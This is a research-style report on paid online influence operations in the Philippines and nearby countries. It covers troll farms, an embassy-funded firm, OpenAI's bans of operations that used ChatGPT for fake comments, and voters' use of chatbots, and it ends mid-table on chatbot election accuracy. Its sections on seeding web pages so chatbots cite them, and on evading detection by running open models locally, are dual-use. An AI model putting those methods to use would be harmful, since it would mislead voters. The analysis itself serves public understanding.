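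Payment is harder to prove when the product is a newspaper article. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, obtained documents about a Russian outfit called "The Company". The documents list news outlets in Argentina and elsewhere as having run its material for money. The journalists and their partners contacted every outlet and interviewed fifteen, all of which denied taking money from Russians. The journalists could not confirm the payments. The Company could have padded the list to impress its client, but outlets that did take money would also have reason to deny it.

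### Who would buy an AI service

These cases involve commercial contractors working for a fee, party or state units working for a superior, or loose groups of volunteers, often with a few paid members, working for a cause.

Contractors have the strongest reason to buy new tools, because they need results to show in order to win the next contract and can bill clients for the tools. They also keep whatever they save on labour, at least until clients realise how much less the work now costs. Hanan used the emu to demonstrate what he could do, just as a Manila strategist won her client with a trending hashtag. A changed chatbot answer could serve the same purpose.

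A party or state unit has less to gain from cutting labour, because its staff are already on the payroll and nobody in the office keeps the savings. But it can wait longer for results. A candidate for mayor needs them within three months, while an army that has fought insurgents for decades could publish web pages for years before a model picked them up. Such a unit might well pay a contractor to influence AI answers even if it kept using its own staff to post comments.

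In Indonesia's 2019 presidential race, the Muslim Cyber Army campaigned under a hashtag calling for a new president. Inside Indonesia's *Election campaigns and cyber troops* quotes Bhisma, who defended the campaign as spontaneous and claimed that sales of T-shirts and other merchandise paid for all of it. If he was right, a volunteer group funded this way would only use free chatbots to write more posts, and would be unlikely to buy a service. Its paid members might buy one if a politician were covering their costs.

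The arrangements often overlap. Wijayanto and Berenschot found unpaid idealists working alongside buzzers who cared only about money. A state can also hire a contractor to do the work of a unit of its own, as a foreign state is alleged to have done in a disputed case in the Philippines.

### InfinitUs and the Chinese embassy

China's embassy in Manila paid InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, a Chinese-owned public relations firm. The firm admits this, but denies that the money bought trolling.

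In April 2025 Senator Francis Tolentino accused the firm of running a "troll farm" for the embassy. He cited an August 2023 service agreement that promised "keyboard warriors" (Santos, 2025, *Philippine senate inquiry brings up China-funded ‘troll farm’*) and produced a September 2023 check for 930,000 pesos, about 16,800 dollars. The firm called the check "real but legal and justified" and said the unsigned agreement was forged (GMA News, *InfinitUs denies contract with Chinese Embassy to ‘hire trolls’*). Its chief executive, Paul Li, testified that the check had paid for a June 2023 event that President Marcos attended (Robles, *Calls for sanctions as Philippine probe accuses Chinese embassy of influence campaign*).

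Tolentino answered with the firm's sales order for 930,000 pesos. Philippine Daily Inquirer's *PR firm helping Chinese Embassy may face treason, senator warns* reports that, according to him, the order covered face masks, face shields and Covid test kits for the event, and the firm submitted it three months after the event. This makes Li's explanation look weak, but it doesn't prove trolling. Tolentino was also seeking re-election that month and stood to gain from a dramatic hearing.

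The reporting that followed is stronger. Reuters' *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines* (2025) draws on internal company documents and interviews with two former employees. Reuters identified at least ten fake accounts from a report the firm had sent to the embassy, which recorded comments by particular Facebook profiles. One account, "Vince Dimaano", praised China's coast guard and its Sinovac vaccine, and posted reviews of local businesses almost identical to those of two other accounts. Another used a stock photograph sold as a "handsome Asian man". Meta confirmed that the accounts broke its rules and removed them, but did not comment on the campaign behind them.

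The documents also include a progress report from November 2024 on an "aggressive comment campaign" against Robert Ace Barbers, a congressman who backed laws on Philippine maritime claims. Late that month, comments on his posts rose from the usual few dozen per post to hundreds. InfinitUs did not answer Reuters' questions, and China's foreign ministry said that Beijing does not interfere in other countries' affairs.

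In December 2025 the news site Rappler published more detail from internal papers, including instructions for new staff. Eleven people ran 300 Facebook accounts and 30 on X, posing as teachers, students and construction workers, and each had to produce 700 to 1,000 comments and shares a month. PCIJ's *Rewriting reality* (2025) puts the operation's cost at 3.7 million pesos. That is close to the total of four checks of 930,000, which would fit a year's contract paid quarterly, but only one check has come to light and the match may be a coincidence. If the contract did last a year, the embassy paid roughly 28 to 40 pesos for each comment or share. By comparison, a star influencer charged 3 million pesos for one video in 2022.

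The embassy's payment and the fake accounts are beyond dispute. The company documents and former employees make it very likely that InfinitUs ran those accounts for the embassy, unless someone forged a large set of papers that happened to match real profiles. The claim that the operation tried to sway the May 2025 election is unproven. Barbers believes it, while Li and Beijing deny it.

Former employees also told Reuters that the firm had created Ni Hao Manila, a news and culture outlet designed to look Filipino-run, and one said the firm had bought fake followers for the outlet. A chatbot is more likely to quote an outlet like this than a comment by Vince Dimaano. The United States, like China, has tried covert persuasion in the Philippines. It used fake accounts there during the pandemic to discredit Chinese vaccines, Reuters revealed in 2024.

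### Two operations on the same Facebook pages

*Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, describes two operations that commented on the same Philippine activists' Facebook posts at the same time. Their targets included the League of Filipino Students and Kilusang Mayo Uno, a left-wing labour federation. Fake profiles in a domestic network accused the activists of being fronts for communist insurgents. Fifty other profiles belonged to Spamouflage, a pro-China network that Meta attributes to Chinese law enforcement. They ignored the activists' politics and used the same comment sections to attack Marcos and promote Sara Duterte.

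In April 2026, both networks were commenting on the activists' posts, many of which were about two university students whom soldiers had killed in a clash with communist rebels. The army said the students were combatants, while student groups said they were civilians. The domestic network's comments kept to the subject of the insurgency, but most of the Spamouflage comments were about corruption and national leaders and read as if they had been written for another page. One Spamouflage comment called for justice for a dead student but misspelled her name.

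DFRLab links the domestic network, with moderate confidence, to the army's 2nd Civil-Military Operations Battalion or to people connected with it. The network relied on six Facebook pages created between February and April 2026. An official-looking page for one of the battalion's companies followed one of the six, which had fewer than 200 followers and few genuine readers. Several accounts that engaged with the network displayed military insignia or listed a military employer, although anyone can fake a Facebook profile. None of this shows that the army ordered the campaign. DFRLab could not rule out that a private contractor ran it for the battalion, and cites work by Ong and Cabañes as a reason to consider this.

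Two of the Spamouflage profiles had uploaded a logo with the name of a Telegram channel that sells Facebook accounts. This suggests that the state-backed operation bought fake profiles from a commercial supplier, much as InfinitUs allegedly bought its followers.

### Taiwan's account of Beijing's contractors

Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's main intelligence agency, told lawmakers in October 2026 that Beijing often launches a story in official media and then uses "online troll armies" and public relations firms to spread it. The bureau counted more than 2.5 million false or disputed items in nine months, up 48 per cent on the year before, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). Beijing has denied such charges in the past.

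The October coverage identifies no public relations firm, but in January the bureau had accused Chinese IT and marketing companies of building fake news sites and managing accounts, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). California Insider's *China Employs Government-Civilian Partnership in Cognitive Warfare Targeting Taiwan, Report Says* names three of the marketing companies, Haixunshe, Haimai and Huya. The bureau says that China's Publicity Department and Ministry of Public Security directed them to set up sites posing as neutral foreign media, including one called "Austria Weekly". The embassy in Manila, by contrast, went to a company with Filipino staff.

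The bureau has a stake in how large the threat appears, and "disputed" can be defined broadly. Outside research offers some support for its claim that the accounts exist. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found suspected China-linked accounts on Threads that mostly criticised the ruling party around the November local elections, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). Posts from 100 of them drew more than 25 million views. The account networks alone cannot show whether a public relations firm was involved, so that part of the claim still rests mainly on the bureau's word.

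### Shared features and Philippine ones

In most of these cases, a coordinator, a marketing firm or a chain of command separates the payer from the people who post, so the payer can deny involvement. Politicians, ministries and embassies all buy from the same kinds of supplier. The workers are usually judged on visible activity, which may be partly why so many exposed accounts had few real readers. The Lowy Institute's *How buzzer politics is reshaping Indonesia's democracy* argues that public knowledge of the trade also does damage, because officials can dismiss real protest as paid.

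The Philippines differs from Indonesia and Thailand mainly in who runs the work. Advertising and public relations people design campaigns for politicians there, while the Indonesian coordinators in the 78 interviews assembled freelancers and the Thai accounts were linked to the army. The Philippines also has unusually many suitable workers. It had overtaken India as the world's call-centre hub by the time *Architects of Networked Disinformation* was published, and the government and the outsourcing industry promoted digital workers as "new national heroes". Foreign clients face little legal risk because the country lacks strong laws against foreign interference. A Manila agency could therefore offer influence over AI answers to both a senator and an embassy, using staff who already write for clients abroad.

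## How paid operators used generative AI in recent Southeast Asian elections

The clearest case of a commercial firm using generative AI (software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request) in a Southeast Asian campaign is a modest one. It came to light through OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rather than the platforms where the material appeared. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts that were mass-producing political comments for a Philippine audience. It linked them to Comm&Sense Inc., a marketing company in Makati, the business district of Metro Manila.

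### Operation "High Five"

OpenAI named the operation “High Five” after its five TikTok channels, many emojis and cheerful tone. According to *Operation “High Five”* (2025), the operators used ChatGPT to analyse social media posts about political events, especially those involving President Marcos, and to suggest themes for replies. For each theme they asked for large batches of comments, typically no longer than ten words, in English and in Taglish, the mixture of Tagalog and English that many Filipinos write online. They also used ChatGPT to draft sales pitches and statistical analyses of the operation.

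The comments praised Marcos or criticised Sara Duterte, whom some of them called "Princess Fiona", possibly after the ogre princess in *Shrek*. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted many of these comments on the operation's own TikTok channels, which started in mid-February 2025, as the Senate campaign opened, and carried the same videos under different captions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the commenting accounts as having no videos, following nobody and usually having ten followers or fewer. On Facebook, the operators commented under news reports by mainstream outlets such as ABS-CBN. Their Facebook profiles typically had no friends, and the first pictures dated from mid-December 2024, so someone had probably prepared the profiles two months before the campaign.

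Real people took almost no notice of High Five. OpenAI found thousands of comments, none with more than single-digit likes, replies or shares, and most with none. The operators wrote in their prompts that they aimed to inundate Facebook comment sections. Under one ABS-CBN post, they posted several hundred of about 23,000 comments, or perhaps one to four per cent. The TikTok channels appeared to do better, with 6,000 to 12,000 followers each and videos that drew from under 100 to over a million views, but OpenAI warns that the operation's own fake activity makes these figures unreliable. OpenAI placed High Five in category 2 of the Breakout Scale, which rates the spread of influence operations from 1 to 6. Category 2 means activity on several platforms with little sign that real people passed it on.

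In its sales pitches, the operation told clients that it had set up five TikTok channels to promote Marcos's agenda. OpenAI thinks the pitches were meant for both a current client and future ones. It names no client and gives no price, so payment is an inference, but a strong one. People campaigning out of conviction don't need sales pitches, and the same ChatGPT accounts also produced ordinary commercial marketing. A video with a million views would look good in such a pitch regardless of who watched it. The politicians whom Ong and Cabañes heard about rarely read reports or approved posts, and a client like that probably wouldn't ask how many of the comments had a single like.

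It is less clear how much the firm saved. A thousand ten-word comments come to 10,000 words, which a quick writer could produce in two or three days. The firm still needed dozens of accounts to post them, and those accounts had no followers, which is probably why nobody saw the comments. ChatGPT made the comments cheaper to write but did not help the firm get an audience, which costs more. It may have saved the firm more on analyzing political discussion and writing pitches, which are tasks for a strategist or someone on her staff.

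OpenAI does not explain how it tied the accounts to Comm&Sense, and outsiders cannot check its internal data. It published screenshots of TikTok and Facebook comments that it had matched to its models' output. When Cabalza (2025) reported the ban on 10 June in *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive*, Comm&Sense had not answered the Philippine Daily Inquirer's request for comment. Cabato, writing for the Influence Industry Project, later found the firm's website and social media pages offline. OpenAI believes the same people tried several times to get back onto ChatGPT after the ban, which suggests they found it useful.

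### Counting AI fakes and cheapfakes

A comment such as "Good job, Mr President" makes no claim that a fact-checker could correct, so High Five's output would hardly register in the main public count of AI fakery during the campaign. That count comes from Tsek.ph, a coalition of Philippine fact-checkers, and covers altered media. *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* (Gonzales and Chua, 2025), which VERA Files published two days before the vote, covers 35 different altered claims that Tsek.ph's partners identified between 11 February and 10 May. Eleven were probably deepfakes, in which AI imitates a person's face or voice or invents a speaker. The other 24 were cheapfakes, misleading images or clips made by simple editing without AI.

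The cheapfakes were often crude, and new versions appeared quickly. Vice Ganda, a popular television host, had genuinely endorsed one Senate candidate, Benhur Abalos. Someone reworked a clip of the endorsement into a series of videos in which the host appeared to back twelve other Senate candidates. An edited picture showed the mayor of Pasig City, Vico Sotto, endorsing the woman running against him.

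The deepfakes used the likenesses of more famous people. One used a photograph that the first lady, Liza Araneta-Marcos, had posted from Rome to make her appear to dance in a campaign video for the Dutertes' candidates. Another attributed a fake statement about Rodrigo Duterte's detention to the basketball player LeBron James. A third showed two armed left-wing candidates among communist insurgents. An AI-generated presenter endorsed Apollo Quiboloy, a religious leader who was running for the Senate from detention. Of the eleven deepfakes, ten had manipulated sound and nine had manipulated video, so at least eight had both.

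By these figures, cheapfakes outnumbered AI fakes by about two to one. But the count is small, and it doesn't measure how many people saw each item. Fact-checkers also choose what to examine, and they are more likely to miss a convincing deepfake than a crude one. Some of the fakes were scam advertisements with no political purpose. Gonzales and Chua did not try to identify who made the items, so their work doesn't show whether paid operators were behind them.

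The tally also leaves out AI-written text, which may have been the more common use. After Duterte's arrest in March 2025, false stories spread that soldiers and police officers were resigning in large numbers. Cabato reports that VERA Files traced the stories to a handful of misleading accounts whose formulaic scripts suggested that AI wrote them. This isn't proof, because people who write to a template also sound formulaic.

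The EU Election Observation Mission's *Philippines 2025 Final Report* (2025) concluded that disinformation had a limited impact on the online campaign, and credited this partly to the election commission and the platforms. Part of its evidence was that VERA Files and Rappler had reviewed only 57 election-related posts. But that number depends on how much the two newsrooms checked, and it cannot show how many people saw or believed the false posts.

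The mission's other findings are less reassuring, and most of them fall outside a narrow definition of disinformation. Some candidates' follower counts jumped by 100,000 overnight, which suggests they bought followers, and some grew by more than a million through artificial means. Interviewees told the observers that troll farms had become harder to detect because they had decentralised and no longer relied on identical messages and hashtags.

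TikTok removed a million accounts and three networks for inauthentic behaviour in the two months before the vote. Cabato notes that TikTok did not reveal whom the networks were helping. The published totals also don't separate hired accounts from accounts that sell followers or run scams, so they can't show how much of the activity was paid politics or how much of it used AI.

### Advertising pages dressed as news

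The largest documented sum in the 2025 online campaign went to political ads from Facebook pages posing as news outlets, a tactic that needs no AI. PCIJ's *2025 candidates use news-like Facebook pages to run millions in ads* (2025) found that a hundred-odd such pages paid Meta, Facebook's owner, more than 48 million pesos between January and March. The biggest openly declared spender on Facebook, the Senate candidate Camille Villar, spent 25 million in the last three months before the election, according to figures Cabato cites.

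Advertising agencies managed many of the pages and paid Meta to boost the posts, which makes this the clearest evidence of paid work in the midterms. But the evidence doesn't show who hired the agencies. Some people listed as page owners did not know that anyone had used their contact details, and others denied any political connection. The beneficiaries included Senator Francis Tolentino, who had made the accusations against InfinitUs, and Makati mayor Abby Binay, though they may not have ordered the advertisements.

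Fatima Gaw, who led the study of covert spending in 2022, likened the pages to astroturfing. PCIJ adds that the pages are harder to detect than crude disinformation because they manipulate the source and do not have to manipulate the message.

One of the best-known pages is Pilipinas Today. Bulatlat's *Election watchdog alarmed over PR firm's ad spending on Facebook* (2024) identified its manager as Sartine IT Solutions, a brand and political consultancy that says it can study an audience of more than 40 million Filipinos. Sartine also runs a news website of the same name. PCIJ found that the websites linked to such pages often lacked proper author names. A firm like this could fill its site with AI-written articles at very little cost, but PCIJ was investigating advertising and did not establish whether people or AI wrote the articles.

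### Cartoon greetings, street interviews and baby pictures

Outside the agencies, AI use was more varied and much harder to count. Lanuza and colleagues, of the Sigla Research Center in the Philippines, saw politicians' cartoon greetings appear before the official campaign period and coordinated attacks on particular camps follow during it. At the national level, rival factions had scaled up their operations against each other. Fieldwork like theirs can identify a practice but is poor at measuring how common it is.

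Some of this AI material repeated an older smear. Pro-Duterte influencers had circulated the "polvoron video", named after a local sweet, which purported to show Marcos using drugs. Fact-checkers debunked it, but Sigla's report on the midterms, as summarised by the news site PressOne.PH, found that AI-generated clips, parody jingles and memes kept the accusation going. The accusation followed a tactic Duterte had used in 2016.

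PCIJ's review of the year's operations describes a more original use of AI. Someone used it to make videos of street interviews in which invented passers-by spoke up for the Dutertes. These passers-by served the same purpose as High Five's invented commenters, but Senator Ronald dela Rosa and Sebastian Duterte, then mayor of Davao City, helped spread one of the videos.

A case from later in 2025 shows how the two techniques can work together. During a scandal over flood-control contracts, Philstar.com found thousands of throwaway comments under more than a dozen AI videos in which senior politicians appeared to confess to corruption. According to PCIJ, the comments caused TikTok's algorithm to treat the videos as viral and push them to real users. Outsiders cannot see how TikTok ranks videos, so this explanation is partly inference. If it is right, even comments with no likes may have helped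 videos spread, and High Five's single-digit engagement on TikTok is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. This would not apply to Facebook, where the firm commented on other people's news reports and had no video of its own to promote.

AI images that earn money may outlast the other uses described in this section. *‘Babification, tribute art’* (Allauigan, 2026) traced a coordinated network of Facebook pages that began with AI images of tributes to Rodrigo Duterte after his arrest. When Sara Duterte announced that she would run for president in 2028, the pages shifted their focus to her. They soften the family's image with sentimental or comic pictures, such as politicians as babies, and use humour against rivals.

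PressOne.PH's *Soft imagery, alternate realities*, from the same investigation, describes how the pages made money. One page, Kwentong Bubwit, sold pillows printed with the baby politicians and made sponsored videos for a brand of nappies. Two others, Duterte News Info and Bagong Pilipinas, earned money through Facebook's scheme for creators. Twinmark used the same clickbait model around 2016, but with poorly paid writers instead of a picture generator. Such pages can support themselves without a political client, although, given their coordination, someone may also be directing them.

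Rules about deepfakes hardly apply to images like those of the vice president as a baby. Viewers can tell they aren't photographs, they contain no appeals for votes, and the pages post all year. Cabato makes the same point about the flood of pro-Duterte AI imagery on TikTok, which included statues and monuments that do not exist. Takedowns are concentrated around elections and target content such as fake endorsements, so entertainment about a politician stays up.

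### A Chinese network that attacked Marcos

Four months after High Five, OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) described a small network of accounts, originating in China, that posted AI-written content about the Philippines. According to the report, the network criticised Marcos in English and Hong Kong's democracy activists in Cantonese. It also wrote about environmental damage that Vietnam had allegedly done in disputed parts of the South China Sea.

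Many of the posts alleged that Marcos had been caught taking drugs or had manipulated elections. The operators used ChatGPT to write text to accompany a video about the drug allegations. OpenAI's models had not made the video, which the Philippine government had already denounced as a deepfake or an altered recording. The operators also asked ChatGPT to suggest niche forums to post on, list common Tibetan names, which other operations have used for fake accounts, and advise them on starting a TikTok challenge. OpenAI judged that ChatGPT was more convenient than a search engine for this research but did not necessarily make the operators more capable.

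Hardly anyone responded to the posts, and often the only replies came from other accounts in the network. In one exchange about Hong Kong, an operator attacked two activists from one account and then defended them from another. Most of the posts were on X, which only about one in ten Filipino internet users use, according to the EU observers, though those users include politicians and opinion leaders. OpenAI put this operation in category 2 as well.

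Philstar.com independently found part of the network still active on X after the ChatGPT accounts were banned. The accounts resembled Spamouflage, the pro-China network that also commented on Philippine activists' pages in 2026, but OpenAI found no technical link between the two. OpenAI also identified no contractor and did not tie the posts to the May 2025 vote. The case therefore shows that someone in China used AI against Marcos, but not whether anyone was paid per post, as workers at a firm like InfinitUs might have been.

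### Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and the Bangsamoro

In Indonesia's presidential election of February 2024, the most conspicuous AI material came from the campaigns themselves. The winner, Prabowo Subianto, a former general with a grim human rights record, appeared as a chubby AI-made cartoon. A deputy chairman of the Golkar party posted a deepfake of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, encouraging people to vote. Neither was covert, since voters could see whose side the material was on. These examples show that Indonesian parties were comfortable using AI, but they are little evidence of whether paid buzzers were. The 78 interviews that are the best source on buzzers' pay and methods took place before ChatGPT existed.

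Singapore voted in May 2025 under a new ban on AI-made footage of candidates. During the campaign, the authorities ordered Meta to block posts by several foreigners, including Malaysian politicians, whom they accused of urging Singaporeans to vote along racial and religious lines. The order is not evidence of hired accounts, because the foreigners posted under their own names, and it did not concern AI.

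Thailand held a general election in February 2026. Twitter and Facebook removed covert Thai networks that they tied to the army, but they did so in 2020 and early 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so those cases don't show how operators there used it or its rivals.

The most recent nationally significant Philippine vote was on 14 September 2026, when the Bangsamoro, the autonomous Muslim region in the south, elected its first parliament. Six weeks earlier, *Misinformation tops list of challenges for Bangsamoro's historic election* (Cortez, 2026) reported that false claims about the vote had become a major hurdle for organisers. The election commission's chairman, George Garcia, had to deny a rumour that the Supreme Court had ordered a postponement. The rumour was plausible because the authorities had already postponed the election twice, first from May to October 2025 and then again.

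Such a rumour needs neither AI nor a budget, so it isn't evidence of paid work. Complaints after the vote were mostly about other things. Sarabia (2026), in *First Bangsamoro parliamentary polls successful despite violence, ballot issues*, reported that the commission considered the election a success despite isolated violence and delays. Rosete (2026), in *BARMM polls plagued by militarization, fraud, violence*, described a heavy military presence that could create a "climate of fear" and keep voters away. Where soldiers and gunmen are the worry, a few thousand fake comments are unlikely to decide a seat.

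### Did AI change any results?

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that people have greatly overestimated AI's influence on elections. Part of their case is that expensive, professional persuasion has so little effect that cheaper persuasion should not do much more. They cite a review of 40 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on voters' choices in American general elections at zero. They also cite an experiment in which researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

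The rest of their case is about how much AI-generated content circulated. In India's 2024 election, researchers examined two million WhatsApp messages and found 1,858 viral ones, fewer than two dozen of which contained AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, deepfakes made up 1.9 per cent of what professional fact-checkers reviewed. A British institute confirmed only 16 viral cases during the United Kingdom's general election. The Philippine figure is much higher, at 11 fakes out of 35, but it isn't directly comparable with the Bangladeshi one. The 35 were all altered media, while the Bangladeshi fact-checkers also reviewed plain false statements. The Philippine share would be much lower if Gonzales and Chua had counted the same way.

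*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which the institute had published earlier, similarly argues that political misinformation is not an AI problem. The Philippine midterms mostly support this. High Five and Nine-emdash Line both drew almost no response. The liberal opposition was the surprise of the election, with its candidates Bam Aquino and Kiko Pangilinan coming second and fifth without the backing of either dominant family. According to CSIS, jobs, poverty and health care were most voters' main concerns. Cabato also credits local government endorsements and policy-based campaigning for some candidates' success.

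The American experiments may not apply to the Philippines, for two reasons. First, most voters in a two-party contest know their side long before the campaign reaches them. A Filipino choosing twelve senators has much less to go on, so a small nudge towards a familiar name might matter more. Second, a six-week experiment would miss effects that build up over years, such as the softening of a family's image. None of the studies of the 2025 Philippine midterms measured an effect on votes in either direction.

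PCIJ concludes that sustained propaganda had worked, citing a Pulse Asia survey that found trust in Marcos falling and trust in Sara Duterte recovering by the end of 2025. But the survey doesn't show that propaganda caused these changes. Marcos's government was in the middle of the flood-control affair, which PCIJ calls the largest corruption scandal in the country's history, and that scandal could have lowered trust in him on its own.

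Cabato's account of the midterms supports the view that AI made old methods cheaper. In 2019 a troll farm employee told her that platforms were cracking down, so workers had to give fake accounts ordinary, non-political posts and write each message individually. By 2025 she saw operators sliding back towards generic copypasta and astroturfing, now using AI to work faster. After Duterte's arrest, for instance, Philstar.com mapped about 200 Facebook accounts that pasted the same message calling the arrest a kidnapping.

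This is surprising, because a language model can reword a message 200 times in a few minutes, which would have defeated a search for identical text. Cabato attributes the undisguised copying to weaker enforcement. Meta's chief executive had announced that the company would stop supporting fact-checking, Meta had closed its CrowdTangle tool, and cuts in American funding had hit the researchers who used to find these networks. Operators who expect nobody to look have no reason to disguise their copies. On this reading, AI rewording would quickly become more useful if platforms started deleting copypasta again.

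The EU observers' interviewees seem to contradict her, since they said troll farms had stopped posting identical messages. Both may be right about different operators. Journalists can more easily find accounts that paste the same sentence than accounts run by a team that rewords everything with AI. OpenAI discovered High Five because it could see its customers' prompts. If the firm behind it had run an open model on its own computers, the comments would have looked like the work of a few dozen unremarkable people.

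The evidence for wider use of AI is better than the evidence for greater effect. Sigla's researchers found AI in local campaigns, and PressOne.PH found pages that rely on it. Linzer and Harper (2025), writing about American elections in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn against mistaking the quiet of 2024 for stability. Simon and Altay cite a study of South Africa's 2024 election in which the few AI videos were so badly made that they were easy to recognise as fakes. Video tools have improved greatly since then, so the counts from 2024 and early 2025 are a poor guide to how many convincing fakes a campaign could produce in 2028. The argument that persuasion is hard does not depend on video quality, and it has held up better.

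Current evidence suggests that AI lowered the cost of routine work in the 2025 Philippine midterms and gave partisans a new source of pictures. It probably did not decide any Senate race.

### Whether anyone tried to change chatbot answers

None of these investigations shows an operator trying to change what a chatbot tells voters. High Five used ChatGPT to write for people on TikTok and Facebook, and Nine-emdash Line used it to write for people on X. PCIJ's round-up of the operations that journalists exposed in 2025 covers vloggers, fake accounts, false news bulletins and deepfakes, all aimed at people looking at feeds or comment sections.

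The lack of reported attempts to influence chatbots' answers is limited evidence that none occurred, because nobody in these cases was in a good position to see one. OpenAI's reports rest largely on what users ask its models to do, and a firm could publish fifty articles about a candidate for ChatGPT to find without ever opening a ChatGPT account. Fact-checkers mostly look at posts that are already spreading, and a page written for a search program may have almost no human readers. To detect an attempt, a researcher would have to ask several chatbots the same questions about a candidate over some months, record which pages they cited, and find out who owned those pages.

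The most likely places to look would be the websites behind the news-like Facebook pages. Agencies with paying clients run some of them, and they cover local politicians whom larger outlets ignore. They also have less competition, since ABS-CBN lost its broadcast franchise in 2020 and CNN Philippines closed later. The Daily Guardian's *The influencer as journalist* quotes Sigla's finding that new channels sprang up to fill the gaps these outlets left. However, the 48 million pesos of advertising was meant to promote the pages to Facebook users, and Facebook ads do not reach chatbots.

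A case in OpenAI's June 2025 report comes closer, but it concerns Germany. Accounts that appeared to come from Russia used ChatGPT to write about the 2025 German election for a Telegram channel with 1,755 subscribers. A website in the Pravda network, a Moscow-linked group of sites, regularly republished the channel's posts word for word. Few Germans would have read the posts on Telegram, but a search program could find them on an open website. OpenAI recorded the copying but did not test whether any chatbot cited the site.

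## What voters ask chatbots, what they are told and whether it moves them

A page written for chatbots can sway an election only if voters ask chatbots about politics, and few Filipinos do so yet. The share of Filipinos who use chatbots for news each week stayed at 9 per cent between 2025 and 2026. Worldwide, the share rose from 7 to 10 per cent, according to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on the same survey of 48 markets. The Philippines was therefore above the average in 2025 and just below it in 2026. Only 1 per cent of people worldwide named chatbots as their main source of news.

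Young Filipinos use chatbots for news less than young people worldwide. Chua puts weekly use at 11 per cent among Filipinos aged 18 to 24 and 3 per cent among those aged 55 and over, compared with 17 and 5 per cent for the youngest and oldest groups worldwide. Seven in ten young Filipinos get news from online creators, which may give them less reason to ask a chatbot.

People who ask chatbots about the news tend to follow it closely already. Worldwide, 18 per cent of the heaviest news consumers use chatbots for news, against 7 per cent of people who look at the news once a day. People on the far left and far right also use them more than average. These users probably have firmer opinions than the undecided voters a campaign most wants to reach.

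Filipinos' low trust in chatbots is weak evidence that they are protected against slanted answers, because most of the people who expressed it don't use chatbots for news. Only users can be misled by the answers, and worldwide 44 per cent of users trust them, compared with 17 per cent of non-users.

The weekly figure also leaves out people who get an AI answer without asking for one. By March 2026 Google had introduced its AI search summaries, called AI Overviews, in every market in the survey except France. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) puts US use of chatbots as a news source at about 10 per cent and of AI summaries in search results at 60 per cent. If Filipinos use Google in a similar way, many more than 9 per cent have read AI answers. Google leaves the summaries out of some news searches, especially on breaking stories, but a search for a senator's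 record is less likely to be affected.

### From looking things up to asking whom to choose

Most people who ask AI systems about politics want to look something up. *When chatbots become political advisers*, from the Polish news site XYZ, describes a survey by researchers at the London School of Economics. One in five Britons used chatbots to find political information in 2026, up from 9 per cent in 2024. Of these users, 36 per cent had checked a claim they had seen elsewhere, 34 per cent had asked about a particular issue and 17 per cent about a particular politician.

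About 4.5 per cent had asked a chatbot whom to vote for in that year's local elections. XYZ doesn't make clear whether this is a share of all respondents or only of those who use AI for politics. If the latter, fewer than one Briton in a hundred had asked.

Filipino users show the same preference for looking things up. Of those who use chatbots for news, 52 per cent ask for summaries, 48 per cent ask follow-up questions and 39 per cent ask the chatbot to find or assess a source. These percentages come from roughly 180 people, so each could be off by about seven points. Requests to find or assess a source matter because advertising agencies run Facebook pages that resemble news outlets. If a chatbot describes such a page as a local news outlet, the agency gains credibility that would otherwise take years to build.

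Chatbot users may check sources more often than publishers fear. Across 27 markets, 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. That means nearly half of the users say they do it. They were also more likely than users of search or social media to click through in order to verify something. People tend to overstate good habits in surveys, so the true share who click through is probably lower.

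Comparing candidates can take hours. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, told NPR that he had spent hours going through his ballot for the 2026 American midterms with ChatGPT. It had refused to help when he raised politics before. This time it offered to compare the candidates on criteria he chose, but added that it should not tell him how to vote. He explained that he usually votes Republican, but not for candidates from Donald Trump's Make America Great Again movement.

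On immigration, ChatGPT gave him several specifics about the Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito. It found much less from her Democratic opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and told him it had not filled the gap with standard Democratic positions. This was the right way to handle missing evidence, but it still left one candidate with a fuller entry than the other. A table comparing the 66 Philippine Senate candidates would favour those who had published the most or paid others to publish for them.

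Other voters told NPR that they use chatbots for minor races that newspapers barely cover, which are the races where chatbots have the least information to draw on. NPR does not estimate how many voters do this. It cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and 42 per cent of those users searched for information with them, but that figure includes searches unrelated to elections.

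The main source on Filipino voters who wanted more than a comparison is still *How GenAI Influenced The 2025 Philippine Election*, by Christian Jaycee Samonte, a researcher at a research and strategy company that relies on AI. The commentary has no sample, and Samonte claims that "more voters" turned to ChatGPT without giving an earlier figure.

Some voters asked whether to abstain in races where nobody shared their values. Others asked for social media posts supporting their chosen candidate, producing without pay the kind of content that astroturfing firms pay for. Many voters acknowledged that the chatbot's reasoning had shaped their final choices to some extent, but insisted that they had made the decision themselves. They often checked the answers, especially when a chatbot missed a candidate's well-known advocacy work.

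### How often the answers are right

Questions about how to register, when to vote and what identification to bring are straightforward because they have official answers. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote fifteen such questions and five loaded ones for each of ten American states, working for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they asked six AI models each question once in English and once in Spanish, and received 2,400 answers. They had already compiled complete answers to the ordinary questions from official sources, and seven analysts graded the replies against them.

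| Model | Accurate and complete in English (%) | Accurate and complete in Spanish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84 | 60 to 64 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66 | about 56 |
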